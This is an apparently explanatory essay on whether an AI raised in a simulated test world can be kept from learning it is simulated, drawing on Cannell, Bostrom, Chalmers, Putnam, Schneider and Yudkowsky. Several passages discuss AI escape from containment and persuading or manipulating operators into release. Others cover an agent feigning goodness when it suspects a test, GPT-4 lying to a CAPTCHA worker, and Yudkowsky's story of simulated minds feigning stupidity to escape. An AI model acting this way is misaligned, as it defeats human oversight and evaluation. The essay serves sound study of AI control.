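# Can a general intelligence inside a simulation be kept from learning the truth about its world?

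## What is the question, and where did it come from?

A simulated world is an environment that a computer program generates and runs, as in a video game. Engineers already train and test AI systems in such environments, and a few writers have proposed raising an artificial mind inside one without ever telling it that its world is simulated. Philosophers, learning theorists and AI safety researchers (who study how to keep AI systems from causing harm) disagree about whether a mind intelligent enough to investigate its surroundings could be kept from finding out.

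The question is whether an AI raised inside a simulation would, if it reasoned well and had enough time, discover the people running it. In one version, the AI grows up in a village in a low-technology fantasy world, which has a system of magic that rewards study but no computers. It learned to see and speak there, and it believes it is one of the villagers. A team of operators outside can monitor its thoughts as it thinks them, pause its world, or rewind it and run it again. Nearly all of this scenario comes from the engineer Jacob Cannell. He described the operators' powers in *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* (2010), a post on the forum LessWrong. He developed the fantasy setting in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022), where he calls a closed test world of this kind a simbox.

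### Two parties and two kinds of belief

The simulator is whoever builds and runs the simulated world and can inspect or change it. In the village case, this is the team of operators. The term refers to people, or conceivably another AI, but never to the software. A simulated agent is an intelligence whose every perception comes from a simulated world. This definition restricts only what the agent perceives, so one program may compute the village while a separate program computes the villager's mind.

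Inside beliefs are about how the simulated world behaves, what is in it and what happened in it. Outside beliefs are about whether the world is a simulation, what it runs on, who runs it and why. An agent may be right about one kind and wrong about the other. The villager may know when the river floods, which root brings down a fever and why a certain spell fails in the rain, and still believe that its world has no maker. A village mystic may correctly believe that someone beyond the sky made everything and watches it, but be wrong about how to treat a fever.

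Beliefs about the world outside the simulation can also be partly right. Cannell's 2010 post describes an openly religious world, in which the operators stage miracles and issue commandments through a false god. The inhabitants would correctly believe that a powerful being exists and can intervene in their affairs, but they would be wrong about its nature and motives, which are presumably what the operators most want to hide.

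### What the simulator wants, and for how long

Keeping an agent from learning the truth could mean that it never asks whether its world is simulated, that it asks and reaches a false answer, or that it asks and stays undecided. A simulator may be able to bring about one of these outcomes but not another.

Cannell's 2022 plan aims mainly for an agent that never asks whether its world is simulated. His simulated villagers would have no words for computation or simulation, and he expects them to be far less able than a modern person to guess their situation. This makes the operators' job easier, since they don't have to refute an idea that no villager has had. But this protection ends once a villager has the idea, which could happen even in a world without computers. Cannell concedes in a footnote that Plato came vaguely near the idea and that ancient Gnostics believed in an early equivalent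 of it. He adds that neither came anywhere near posing a danger to a simulator. That seems fair, but it changes the claim from saying that the villagers won't think of the idea to saying that they won't be able to do much about it.

In 2010, Cannell's default was for the inhabitants to hold a false belief. The operators would make a world that looks complete in itself, erase its flaws and avoid direct contact, so that the inhabitants would reasonably conclude that nothing lies beyond it. Cannell was amused that atheism, which most of his readers thought uniquely rational, would be an error there. A false belief has to be maintained, because an agent that holds one can test it, and the operators then have to remove any evidence against it.

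Cannell treated undecided agents, or agnostics, as close enough to atheists for a simulator's purposes, because people who spread their belief over several possibilities seldom act on any of them. That may be true of most human agnostics, but it is a weak basis for a general rule, because whether a possibility is worth acting on depends on the stakes as well as the probability. One of the post's critics gave the example of the film *The Truman Show*, whose hero unknowingly lives on a giant television set. He escapes by doing little more than noticing that something is fishy and pushing where it seems fishiest.

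The question also needs a duration. A simulator might want to keep an agent ignorant for a day, for the length of a test run, or forever. Cannell wrote in 2010 that the operators "wouldn't need to keep the charade up forever", because they could run the agents faster than real time until human technology caught up, or promote the best-behaved ones and eventually let the rest know. If the agents run fast, a short period for the operators may be a very long one for the agents. The period should be measured in the agents' time, since that is the time they have to discover the truth. Some of the apparent disagreement disappears once each side states its period, since an agent could stay ignorant through a short test and still find out eventually.

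### Suspicion as a matter of odds

An agent does not pass in one step from ignorance to knowledge. It grows more or less confident, and Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, says by how much. In its odds form the rule takes one line:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose the villager puts the odds that somebody built its world at 1 to 1,000, then notices that two distant hillsides have identical patterns of stones. If such a repetition is 50 times as probable in a built world as in an unbuilt one, the odds rise to 50 to 1,000, or 1 to 20. A second, independent discovery with the same likelihood ratio raises them to 50 to 20, so the villager now thinks its world was probably built.

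Much of a simulator's work is keeping the likelihood ratio near one. Two worlds are observationally equivalent if they would give the agent the same observations whatever it did. The ratio between such worlds is always exactly one, so no observation can change the agent's odds, and what it believes depends on the odds it started with. If neither sees anything unusual, an agent that starts at even odds of being in a simulation stays deeply suspicious, while one that starts at 1 to 1,000,000 stays untroubled.

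### Bostrom's argument

The best-known argument for starting with high odds that we live in a simulation comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Simulation Argument* (2003), a newspaper version of his academic paper of the same year, he says there is a significant probability that the reader lives in a computer simulation, and that he means this literally. He dismisses as ridiculous the plot of the film *The Matrix*, where machines keep human brains in tanks to produce power.

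Bostrom assumes that a suitable computer program could have conscious experiences, and that a technologically mature civilisation would have the computing power to run enormous numbers of simulated people like its own ancestors. He infers that at least one of three statements is true: almost all civilisations at our level die out before reaching that maturity, almost no mature civilisation wants to run many such simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation, in which case we very probably do too. He does not claim to know which of the three is true.

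The arithmetic behind this is short. Let *f* be the fraction of civilisations that reach maturity, and *N* the average number of ancestor simulations that each of those runs. If each simulation contains about as many people as one real history, then for every person in a real history there are *f* × *N* people in simulated ones. The fraction of all such people who live in simulations is therefore

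*fN* / (*fN* + 1)

and the odds of being one of them, for somebody with no other evidence, are *fN* to 1. If one civilisation in a thousand survives and each survivor runs a million simulations, the odds are 1,000 to 1. To escape the conclusion one has to hold that *f* or *N* is very small, and the first two alternatives say just that.

An agent could reason its way to Bostrom's odds even in a simulation with no flaws. (Bostrom also remarked that a simulator could edit the mind of anyone who noticed a flaw.) But the agent would need to know what computers are and have some idea of what civilisations might do with them. The villager has no such knowledge. Even if it invented computers, it would have to assume that the technology of its own world is some guide to the technology outside. That assumption is safe in a simulation of the simulator's own ancestors but unsafe in a world that runs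 on magic.

### Chalmers's leakproof world

Bostrom asked whether we are simulated agents, and the philosopher David Chalmers considered the case where we are the simulators. In a 2009 talk, Chalmers discussed the singularity, a hypothetical process in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. The process ends in superintelligence, which *The Singularity: A Reply* describes as intelligence far beyond the human level. Chalmers wanted a "leakproof" singularity. A blog report of the talk, *The leakproof singularity* (2009), lists his rules: create AI in simulated worlds, allow no red pills (the pill in *The Matrix* lets a person leave the simulation), let in no external input, and go slow. The operators could watch the agents, but the agents must not be able to tell how the operators react, because they could use that to learn to manipulate the operators.

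The published paper, *The Singularity* (2010), is less hopeful. Chalmers starts with the advantage of a virtual world: an AI inside it cannot act directly on ours. The designers can even choose its laws so that no action within it opens a way out. But an AI that nobody observes is useless, and once people observe it, it can affect them. They will presumably also have the means to release it. An AI that knows this and can talk to them has ample opportunity to persuade them, for instance by offering to cure diseases or end poverty. Even without talking, an AI that has read human texts could model human psychology and behave in whatever way would lead an unseen observer to let it out.

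Chalmers infers that information must not leak in, just as the AI must not leak out. Even disciplined designers can't keep all information out, because the world they build is itself evidence about them. They can minimise its quirks, but a superintelligence might still find some they overlooked. Even if it found none, it might plan an escape because designers could exist, which is a reason not to assume that an agent unsure whether they exist is harmless. Chalmers says of a confined superintelligence that "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will", and he calls the leakproof singularity an unattainable ideal.

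Chalmers's conclusion is stronger than his argument supports, because he shows that a designed world must carry some trace of its design but not that the trace must contain enough information to be useful. For that step he relies on a general estimate of what a superintelligence could do. He is also pessimistic only about superintelligence. He thinks it reasonable to expect that people could observe earlier systems, at or somewhat above the human level, for at least an initial period without giving them any control, so he recommends building AI in virtual worlds.

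### The forum debate

Commenters on LessWrong were hostile to Cannell's 2010 post. One called its scheme a naive security measure and asked whether a group of ten-year-olds could fool a brilliant adult manipulator in the same way. Another pointed out that games look realistic because their players cannot build a microscope or a particle collider, but minds living in the game would build both. A third thought the scheme was circular because people who could already make such a world and design the minds in it would have little left to learn from running it.

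Cannell replied to his critics that the question was whether anyone could build a universe in which no intelligence would have enough information to conclude that someone had built it. He then asked how they knew that nobody had built our own universe, if a sufficiently intelligent agent can always discover the truth.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence alone is always enough to discover the truth, but it is less useful to someone who wants to build a simbox. Our own ignorance would show at most that a universe as large and consistent as this one can hide its origin from minds like ours. Cannell more or less granted this when he said that the argument turns the problem into whether people can build a simulation as good as our universe. One commenter claimed to be confident only of not living in a simulation written by agents "dumber than me", and the people simulating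 a superintelligence would be dumber than it is.

Cannell had a second argument, about a perfect reasoner shut inside the game *Pac-Man*. The rules of the game explain everything it sees, but so do infinitely many more complicated stories, including the true one, in which apes evolve, invent computers and write *Pac-Man*. The reasoner can only prefer the simplest explanation, which is that nothing exists but the game. Cannell sets the starting odds by simplicity, while Bostrom sets them by counting people, and the two methods can give very different figures. Cannell's argument shows that the reasoner cannot be certain of the truth, but not that its suspicion must stay low in a world with more in it than a maze. Cannell said himself that what mattered was how the result scales up. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has since argued the opposite, that we should expect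 a general intelligence to find out the truth.

### Why it matters for testing AI

Chalmers wanted simulated worlds chiefly for containment, but by 2022 Cannell cared more about testing. Developers want to know how an AI will treat people once it has real power, but they cannot safely find out by giving it that power. So Cannell proposes to let an agent grow up in a simulated world, acquire great magic, and face a final choice. It can give up its life to resurrect and empower everyone else, or rule forever at their expense. Human judges score what it does, but the scores never reach the agent, so it cannot learn to please the judges.

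The judges learn something from this only if the agent takes the choice at face value. Cannell thinks a fully aware agent might be hard to contain, but he worries more that its awareness could spoil the test. Even an agent that knows nothing about computers could spoil it. If the agent expects a god to judge it after death, it has a selfish reason to behave well, and the judges could not tell its selfishness from kindness. So Cannell spends more effort on the religions of his worlds than on their physics. He would prefer villagers who don't believe in divine judgement or, failing that, villagers whose gods reward conduct unrelated to altruism.

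An agent's slight suspicion that it is being tested may be enough to ruin the result. A wholly selfish agent might value ruling its world at 1 and the possible reward for passing a test at 100. It would then do better by pretending to be good whenever it thinks the chance of that reward is above one in a hundred. The operators could catch it by reading its thoughts as it decides, but Cannell doubts that they would have the resources to probe every important decision this closely.

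## Are the everyday beliefs of a mind raised in a simulation false?

We need to know which of a simulated agent's beliefs are false before we can ask whether it would correct them. The villager in Cannell's fantasy world believes that a tree stands outside its door, but the computer that runs the village contains no bark or sap. If that makes the villager wrong about the tree, it is wrong about nearly everything, and studying the tree more closely will only give it more false beliefs about wood. If the villager is right about the tree, most of its beliefs are true, and the simulation's operator only has to keep it from correcting a few false ones.

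Philosophers usually discuss the problem through the story of the brain in a vat. A scientist keeps a brain alive in a tank and connects it to a computer, which simulates a world and sends the brain the signals that a body in that world would send. The brain thinks it is walking in the sunshine when it is in a dark laboratory. On the traditional view, the brain is deluded about almost everything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat*, the story comes from Descartes's evil genius, a godlike deceiver who makes his victim wrong about everything. Sceptics use it to argue that nobody knows anything about the external world, since our experience would be the same if we were in the tank.

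### Putnam and the word "vat"

The philosopher Hilary Putnam attacked the sceptics' story in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He relied on semantic externalism, the view that the meaning of a person's words depends partly on that person's surroundings. He had earlier imagined a planet just like Earth except that its rivers and seas contain a different liquid, which looks and tastes like water. Somebody on Earth and a double on the other planet may feel and picture exactly the same things when they say "water", but each refers to the liquid at home. For the brain in the vat, the argument goes as follows:

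1. A word refers to a kind of thing only if things of that kind have a suitable causal connection with the speaker's use of the word.
2. A brain that has spent its whole life in a vat has no such connection with real vats. Its tank keeps it alive, but that helps it to use every word it has, and "vat" no more than the rest. What prompts it to say "vat" is the part of the program that produces images of vats.
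3. So its word "vat" refers at most to something in the program and not to the tank in the laboratory. The same goes for "brain".
4. When it says "I am a brain in a vat", it therefore says that it is a simulated brain in a simulated vat. That is false, because in its simulated world it has a body and walks about.
5. Somebody who has never been in a vat also says something false with this sentence.
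6. So the sentence is false whichever of the two says it.

The argument's conclusion is about a sentence and does not change the fact that the brain is in a tank. Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, compares the argument to a proof that nobody is in the Matrix, because that name refers to a particular machine in a film and we are not in that machine. We could still be in *a* matrix, meaning any computer simulation of a world. He thinks that "brain", like "water", gets its meaning from samples in the speaker's surroundings, whereas words such as "cause", "friend" and "computer" mean the same in every world. So the brain can correctly think that its mind receives its inputs from a computer simulation.

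This matters to a simulator because, if Putnam's argument covered every word, a simulated agent could not state the truth about its situation, let alone discover it. If Chalmers is right, the agent can state it as soon as it has the idea of a computer. Most philosophers seem to doubt that externalism about meaning has such strong consequences. Chalmers's *Online Appendices for Reality+* cite a 2020 survey in which only 8% of respondents chose externalism as the strongest reply to scepticism about the external world.

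Putnam also suggested that the brain's ordinary beliefs may be true, because its words refer to processes in the computer. Chalmers agrees that they are true but doubts that a causal theory of reference can prove it. Early chemists used the word "phlogiston" for a substance they thought escaped from burning things. Real events caused them to use the word, but it referred to nothing. The causal theory doesn't rule out that the villager's word "tree" also refers to nothing.

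### Chalmers and the tree made of bits

Chalmers, who later proposed raising AI in virtual worlds, argues from three hypotheses about our world rather than from a theory of reference. The hypotheses are that computation underlies physics, that beings outside space and time created the physical world, and that our minds lie outside physical space and interact with it. We can't rule out any of them, but none gives us reason to doubt that there are tables. Somebody who learned that electrons consist of bits would go on believing in tables, just as physicists did after they discovered quantum mechanics. Many people believe in a creator and are sure that they have hands. Descartes believed that his mind was not physical, but he could still be right about where his body was.

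The three hypotheses together are no more harmful to everyday beliefs than they are separately. If we add that the creators designed the computation to simulate a world, the hypotheses together describe the situation of a brain that has always lived in a simulation. (If the simulation also computes the mind, the third hypothesis does not apply.) So a person who discovers they are in this situation should conclude that tables consist of bits, not that tables don't exist.

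The book *Reality+* (2022) reaches the same conclusion with a shorter argument, which Chalmers sets out in *Précis of Reality+*. Photons are whatever does the things that physics attributes to photons. In a simulation, digital entities do those things, so photons there are digital entities. The argument relies on a form of structuralism, the idea that the truth of our ordinary claims about the physical world depends mainly on its pattern of causes and effects. A faithful simulation has roughly the same pattern as the world it simulates.

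On this view, the villager's word "tree" refers to a virtual tree, which exists inside the computer, so its belief is true. The operators are also right when they say there are no trees in the computer, because their word refers to the trees of their own world. The villager has no belief about what its trees ultimately consist of. It is mistaken only if it also decides, say, that wood is a basic substance not made of anything else.

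Terence Horgan and Christopher Peacocke reject this, and Chalmers replies to them in *The Simulation Hypothesis* (2024). Horgan holds that experience acquaints us directly with spatial properties, and that nothing in the computer has them. The villager sees the tree as standing between the door and the river, but no object in the machine stands between two others in that sense. Chalmers answers that experience presents an apple as covered with a simple quality of redness, and although science found no such quality there, we still rightly call apples red. He thinks relativity showed in much the same way that space isn't as we naively picture it, so the villager's spatial beliefs are no more false than ours.

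Peacocke imagines a world with two dimensions of space, in which sounds interact only with other sounds of similar pitch and can move up and down in pitch. Pitch then behaves in some ways like a third dimension, but it isn't space. Chalmers replies that if pitch had also always caused our experiences of that dimension, we would say we had discovered that the dimension consists of pitch. He admits that the case is less clear if pitch plays no part in perception.

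Chalmers's case is stronger for colour than for space, and the dispute is still open. But it has limited bearing on the simulator's problem. Horgan and Chalmers can agree on everything the villager will see and on every prediction it will get right, so the villager could not find out which of them is correct by experimenting on the tree. If Horgan is right, the villager's error about the tree would depend on an outside belief, because the villager could correct it only by first learning that its world is simulated.

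### Errors that remain

A mind's beliefs about virtual trees can be true only if it has spent its life among them. Chalmers imagines a man who was moved into a simulation yesterday and now seems to be gambling in Las Vegas. His words got their meanings outside the simulation, so by "Las Vegas" he means the city in Nevada, and he is wrong to think he is there. He is still right about where he was born. An AI that learned its words from human writing before its developers put it in a simulated town would be more like this gambler than the villager.

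The errors are reversed if the simulator has just created both the world and the agent, including fossils and memories. The agent is then right about the present and wrong about the past. Some simulators might build only the agent's neighbourhood and add to it as the agent travels, in which case its beliefs about the next country are false until it goes there. Others might leave out everything microscopic, which would make the agent's beliefs about biology and physics false, but not its beliefs about furniture. Chalmers concludes that the hero of *The Truman Show*, whose tables and chairs are made of wood, is still worse off than the people in *The Matrix* because he is wrong about far more.

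Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, argues that if we are in a simulation, there is a significant chance that it is small or brief, and then many of the people and things we care about don't exist. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies that an absent place is hard to fake. If a simulation contains only New York, a New Yorker who comes home from San Francisco still needs detailed memories of it, which the simulator can produce only from a detailed model of San Francisco. Phone calls and video need convincing people at the other end, who need friends of their own to talk about. To fake the outside world well enough, the simulator would have to simulate it. Chalmers still allows at least a one in ten chance that, if we are in a simulation, it is small. He also concedes that a fairly isolated population from an earlier era,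 such as Cannell's villagers, might be easier to simulate. The villagers' beliefs about a distant capital that they know only from pedlars could easily be false.

The villager could still be wrong to believe that other people have minds. Its neighbour might be a program that produces speech and gestures without experiencing anything. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that simulators might well prefer such programs, which may take less computing power and cannot suffer. Chalmers admits that structuralism does little to rule this out, since he applies it to the physical world but not to consciousness. A change of meaning made the villager's belief about the tree true, but it can't do the same here, because the villager has a mind of its own and means by "mind" what we mean.

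Staged events can also produce false beliefs. Suppose two villagers drink from a well and recover from a fever because the operators intervened to cure them. A witness who concludes that the water heals is wrong, whatever "water" refers to. If the operators had instead written a rule that the well cures everyone who drinks from it, the same conclusion would be true, because healing would be an ordinary property of the well in that world.

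### Schneider's illusory world

Some simulators would deliberately produce many such errors. The philosopher Susan Schneider accepts that simulated objects are real but holds that a simulated world can still be an illusion. In *Illusory world skepticism* (2024), Schneider imagines a superintelligent AI called Pandora, who makes a world as different from her own as she can. Pandora gives it invented laws of nature, a false history and a made-up religion, and fills it with AIs that spread disinformation. Schneider considers a world illusory if its architect sets out to deceive the inhabitants on a large scale. Climate models don't meet this criterion, because their makers aim for accuracy.

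Schneider thinks that we might be in such a world. If Bostrom's argument is right and we are simulated, the simulator probably belongs to a civilisation far older than ours, and the most advanced civilisations probably consist of superintelligent AIs. AI systems already deceive people. In a test, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out robots) and told him that it was a human with poor eyesight. So she considers a deceptive simulator a serious possibility, though perhaps less than ten percent likely. The step from deceptive AI systems to a deceptive simulator is the weakest, because a lie told to get past a puzzle is poor evidence of a wish to build a false universe. Chalmers adds that an AI able to simulate a universe would be far more advanced than today's systems and might have outgrown their faults. But nobody needs to estimate this probability for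 Cannell's village, because its operators certainly mean to hide something.

Chalmers's main reply is that a simulator may intend to deceive and fail. The machines in *The Matrix* may have meant to create the illusion that there are tables, but if tables can consist of bits, the people were right that there are tables and the machines made a philosophical mistake. Similarly, the laws Pandora invented are the actual laws of her creatures' world. The creatures don't know the laws of Pandora's own world, but they needn't have false beliefs about them.

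That deals with the laws but not with the history or the religion, and Chalmers doesn't claim otherwise. He agrees that partly illusory worlds are possible and denies only that everything in a world could be an illusion. A follower of his could add that the simulator's motive doesn't affect which of the inhabitants' beliefs are true. If a deceiver and an honest modeller built identical worlds, their inhabitants would be right and wrong about the same things. The motive still matters because a deceiver will keep faking whatever the agent is likely to check.

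### Five beliefs of one agent

An agent might grow up in a simulated town more modern than Cannell's village. The simulation models the trees in full detail, but only the outward appearance and behaviour of the next-door neighbour. The simulator started the town forty years ago, with ruins and chronicles that seem to go back 5,000 years. The simulation leaves out the circuits of the town's computers. When the agent asks its computer to multiply two long numbers, a machine outside the simulation calculates the product and sends it to the screen.

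The verdicts below follow from these philosophers' positions, though none of them has considered this town. Chalmers uses "virtual realism" to mean the view that virtual objects are real.

| The agent's belief | Traditional view | Putnam's causal theory | Virtual realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a tree in my garden | False | True | True |
| My neighbour has a mind | False | False | False |
| The world is 5,000 years old | False | False | False |
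| My computer really did that calculation | False | Arguably true | False |
| Nothing lies outside this world | False | Arguably true | False |

Schneider would presumably agree with the virtual realist about the last four. She would also accept that the tree is real, but she would call the whole town an illusion if the simulator meant to deceive.

For a virtual realist, the belief that the town's computer did the multiplication is false, because that computer is only a screen. Computing requires a certain structure of causes and effects, including what would have happened if the agent had typed different numbers. A simulated computer with simulated circuits has that structure and really computes, just as virtual germs really cause virtual disease. (The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus agreed with Chalmers that most beliefs in a simulation are true, but thought that beliefs about causes would be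 the exception.) On a causal theory of reference, however, "my computer" might refer to whatever regularly produces the answers. That is the machine outside, which did do the multiplication, so the belief would be true.

The causal theory also gives an odd result for the agent's belief that nothing lies outside its world. The agent learned the word "outside" from houses and gardens, so the word may refer only to a relation between places in the simulated world. Nothing is outside the simulated world in that sense, so the agent's belief could be true. The agent can avoid the problem by asking whether something that is not part of its world caused that world to exist. If "cause" means the same inside the simulation as outside it, the answer is yes.

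Other versions of the town would make some of these verdicts harder to reach. The beliefs that remain in dispute are these:

- **There is a tree.** Horgan and Peacocke would call this false and Chalmers would call it true, however detailed the tree.
- **My neighbour has a mind**, if the simulation models the neighbour's whole brain. This depends on whether computation is enough for consciousness. Chalmers thinks that it probably is, while the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith suspects that consciousness needs the electrical activity of living cells.
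- **The world is 5,000 years old**, if the simulator wrote the chronicles by running a rough simulation of the earlier centuries. A convincing past may be as hard to fake as San Francisco, and then some of that history did happen.
- **My computer really did that calculation**, if the simulation models part of the machine and takes shortcuts with the rest.
- **Nothing lies outside this world.** All sides agree that something does, but they disagree about whether the agent's sentence denies it.

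## Why would a general intelligence be expected to find out?

A villager who is right about the trees in its world may still be wrong about the healing well, the world's age and whether anybody made it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his colleague Nate Soares think a sufficiently intelligent AI would recognize such errors. "It's hard to make a smart AI believe falsehoods," they write in *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities* (2025).

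They were arguing against a plan that is nearly the reverse of Cannell's. Cannell wants a simulated agent to think that its world is all there is. The other plan is to make an AI in the real world think it may be in a simulation, so that it hesitates to harm people in case its makers are watching. In *A testable framework for AI alignment*, the engineer Josef Habdank (2026) proposes a version of this plan. He claims that psychopaths behave less antisocially if they believe that something always watches them and that consequences are certain, and he wants to give AI systems a similar belief. Both plans require a capable mind to be wrong about whether its world is a simulation, so an argument against one also bears on the other.

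Yudkowsky and Soares don't set out their argument step by step, but their essays supply the steps:

1. A general intelligence can form and test hypotheses about any subject, including its own situation.
2. A false belief conflicts somewhere with true ones.
3. With enough computation, the agent can work out the consequences of its beliefs until it meets the conflict.
4. It has a reason to look, because knowing its true situation would help it to achieve almost any goal.
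5. So it will eventually find the false belief and correct it.

### Forming a hypothesis and testing it

The answer depends largely on what "general" means, but even a broadly capable agent may find it easier to form a hypothesis than to test it, and some hypotheses may be impossible for it to test. Yudkowsky points out that Bernhard Riemann invented his geometries of curved space before Einstein had a use for them. A villager who has never seen a computer might similarly reach the idea of a simulation through mathematics, by wondering whether a long enough list of rules could describe a whole village.

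Testing the idea is harder. In *On whether we're living in a simulation*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks what evidence could bear on it. He would change his mind if the Windows error screen appeared across the sky or a voice spoke to him from a burning bush, but he doesn't expect either. Otherwise, he suggests asking how hard it is to simulate the known laws of physics on a computer, a question researchers can make progress on. The answer still wouldn't settle whether an agent's world is simulated, because the agent knows only the computers of its own world, and the simulator's may work differently.

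The hypothesis that a world is a simulation predicts almost nothing alone. It becomes testable when the agent adds an assumption about the simulator, such as that it saves computation by copying distant hillsides. The agent can therefore rule out particular kinds of simulator without ruling out that its world is simulated.

A careful reasoner inside a simulation might have grounds to dismiss the truth. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, argues that rationality requires us to give the idea that we live in a simulation a negligible probability before we look at any evidence. He compares it to the idea that everything will turn into plum jam tomorrow, or that undetectable angels fill the café he is sitting in. Our observations don't rule these out, but we shouldn't take them seriously, and a simulation likewise adds a layer of reality that nobody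 has observed. Schwarz also thinks that most programs that simulate a person would produce poorer and more chaotic experiences than his. He rejects Bostrom's argument because it uses scientific findings about brains and computers to reach a conclusion that would give us reason to distrust our science.

A villager who reasoned like this in a well-made simulation would be confidently wrong, and greater intelligence would not help. But its confidence would depend on the simulation staying well made. Schwarz starts from very low but nonzero odds that he is in a simulation, partly because his experience is coherent. If the villager's world began to look incoherent, the same reasoning would count in favour of a simulation, although Schwarz would need more evidence than Bostrom to be persuaded.

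### How facts hang together

The second premise comes from Yudkowsky's *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008), which uses a pebble as an example. The pebble's crystals and mix of elements depend on the planet where it formed, and ultimately on the laws of physics, so somebody who studied it closely enough could learn a good deal about both. If a person lies about where they found it, a geologist may say it is the wrong kind of rock for that beach, or not worn enough. The liar then needs a second lie to protect the first. In another example, a man who invents a business trip soon has to invent a secretive client and an absent boss.

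Yudkowsky doesn't claim that this catches every liar. A penny on Earth pulls on the Moon, but it accelerates the Moon by only about 4.5 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared, so it would be extremely hard to work out from the Moon whether the penny landed heads or tails. Most connections between facts are also too weak for anyone to notice. Even his pebble example turned out to be doubtful. He reports in *Dark Side Epistemology* (2008) that, according to a geologist, most driveway pebbles come from beaches, so an expert couldn't tell a driveway pebble from a beach pebble.

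His earlier essay *What is Evidence?* (2007) gives a necessary condition for detecting a lie. In terms of Bayes' rule, some observation must have a likelihood ratio other than one. Observationally equivalent worlds fail this condition by definition. The second premise therefore does not hold for every false belief, because an agent's beliefs can agree with one another and with everything it will ever see and still include a false one.

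The simulator also has an advantage over the liar, because the simulator can change the pebble. One commenter on *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* said that gravity has almost no effect on a pebble's internal structure, so the same pebble could exist under a very different law of gravity. Another asked whether someone with the powers of a god could alter the laws of physics until they produced exactly the same pebble in completely different circumstances. Yudkowsky's line, "Only God can tell a truly plausible lie", allows for this, because the operators come close to being God inside the village.

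But although the operators can change anything in the simulation, they can't foresee every consequence. Yudkowsky thinks that people's lies often fail because the liars don't think of all the other facts they would need to change. The program works out the consequences of any law of nature the operators write, but they have to work out the consequences of an exception themselves. If they cure two villagers at the well, they must decide what happens to every later patient, to the sick cow that drinks there and to the bucket that somebody carries to the next valley. If they forget one of these, the villagers could discover that the water doesn't heal. The false belief that nobody made the world is much easier to maintain, because few events in a villager's life would turn out differently if it were true.

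### Yudkowsky's story about a message

The best-known illustration of the third premise is Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008). It takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and people as brilliant as Einstein are common. One night the stars begin to change in brightness, one each second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The stars lie all over the galaxy, yet their changes reach Earth in perfect sequence, so somebody or something must have aimed them here. People treat bright and dim as the two digits of a binary code. After 4,194,304 digits, or about a month and a half, the stars stop changing.

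The digits form a grid, and after studying it for ten years, the best minds on Earth are left with two theories. Either the grid is a picture of objects in a space with five dimensions, or it encodes a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that changes by fixed rules. The first 128 digits of a second grid are enough to show that the first theory is right, because they fit small movements of the objects in the five-dimensional space. The third grid shows how those movements speed up and slow down. By the fifth, the physicists can predict almost exactly what they will see.

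Millennia later, the pictures show creatures with tentacles trying to teach people a sign for "rock". People infer that the creatures are not very bright, and that our universe is a simulation running on the creatures' computer. People pretend to be stupid, slowly persuade the creatures to connect them to the creatures' version of the internet, and trick one creature into mixing chemicals that assemble themselves into tiny machines. From when the creatures begin speaking to people, this takes half a billion years for people but only three days for the creatures.

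Yudkowsky meant the story as an answer to people who say there is a limit to what anyone can learn from a finite amount of data. He agrees but thinks the limit lies far beyond anything scientists have achieved. An ideal reasoner would use Solomonoff induction, which considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and revises the weights by Bayes' rule. On average, one binary digit can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, so four million digits could in principle pick out one hypothesis from 2 to the power of four million equally likely ones. The message in the story is repetitive, so it carries less information than that. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple.

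A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal replied in 2023 that the observations must suit the question. Two apples on a webcam fall side by side without visibly moving towards each other, which if anything counts against the idea that masses attract. The attraction between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is billions of times weaker than the force of a gentle breeze. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a specially made balance and a cage to keep out the wind to measure the attraction between two balls. More video wouldn't help much, since each new frame would add little to the first twenty. Near the end of the post, titotal revealed that its pictures of an apple and some grass were computer graphics, drawn by programs that contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's.

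titotal's trick with the pictures shows that a simulator can leave out a law without leaving a visible gap, though any real agent would have more to go on than three frames of video. If the villager looks for the simplest laws behind its observations, it may find the simulation's laws and still learn nothing about the laws of the simulator's own world.

The people in Yudkowsky's story avoid this difficulty because the creatures send them pictures of the world outside. Cannell objected in *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* that the plot depends on "a large and obvious grand reveal" by the simulators. If information enters a simulated world only during its construction, and afterwards only flows out, there is no message to decode, and no amount of computation can make up for its absence.

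Cannell's reply answers the story but doesn't refute the third premise. Whatever the builders put into the world at the start is also information about them, and the agent has its whole life to study it. Cannell's own operators wouldn't keep the world closed either, since he suggested that they could influence it through dreams, subtle rearrangements of reality and occasional control of minor characters. They would choose when to intervene in response to events in the village, and an observant villager could learn a little about what they want from each choice.

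### A reason to look

An agent that knew about its simulator could achieve most goals more easily. If the villager wants to rid its valley of fever, the operators could do it with a few keystrokes. Soares similarly argues that an AI can use more computing power for almost any purpose, so it has a reason to find out whether there is more than it can see.

An agent may also discover a truth that it wasn't looking for. Soares imagines trainers who don't want an AI to notice that the Earth is round. They feed it the writings of flat-earthers, which works while the AI knows very little. But the AI goes on to learn trigonometry, how shadows behave and where the cities of Alexandria and Syene are, all for ordinary reasons. It can then calculate the Earth's circumference from the difference between the shadows in the two cities, as Eratosthenes did. The trainers can't catch the belief while it is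 weak, because the AI doesn't hold it until it combines these facts. They also can't forbid trigonometry without making the AI useless.

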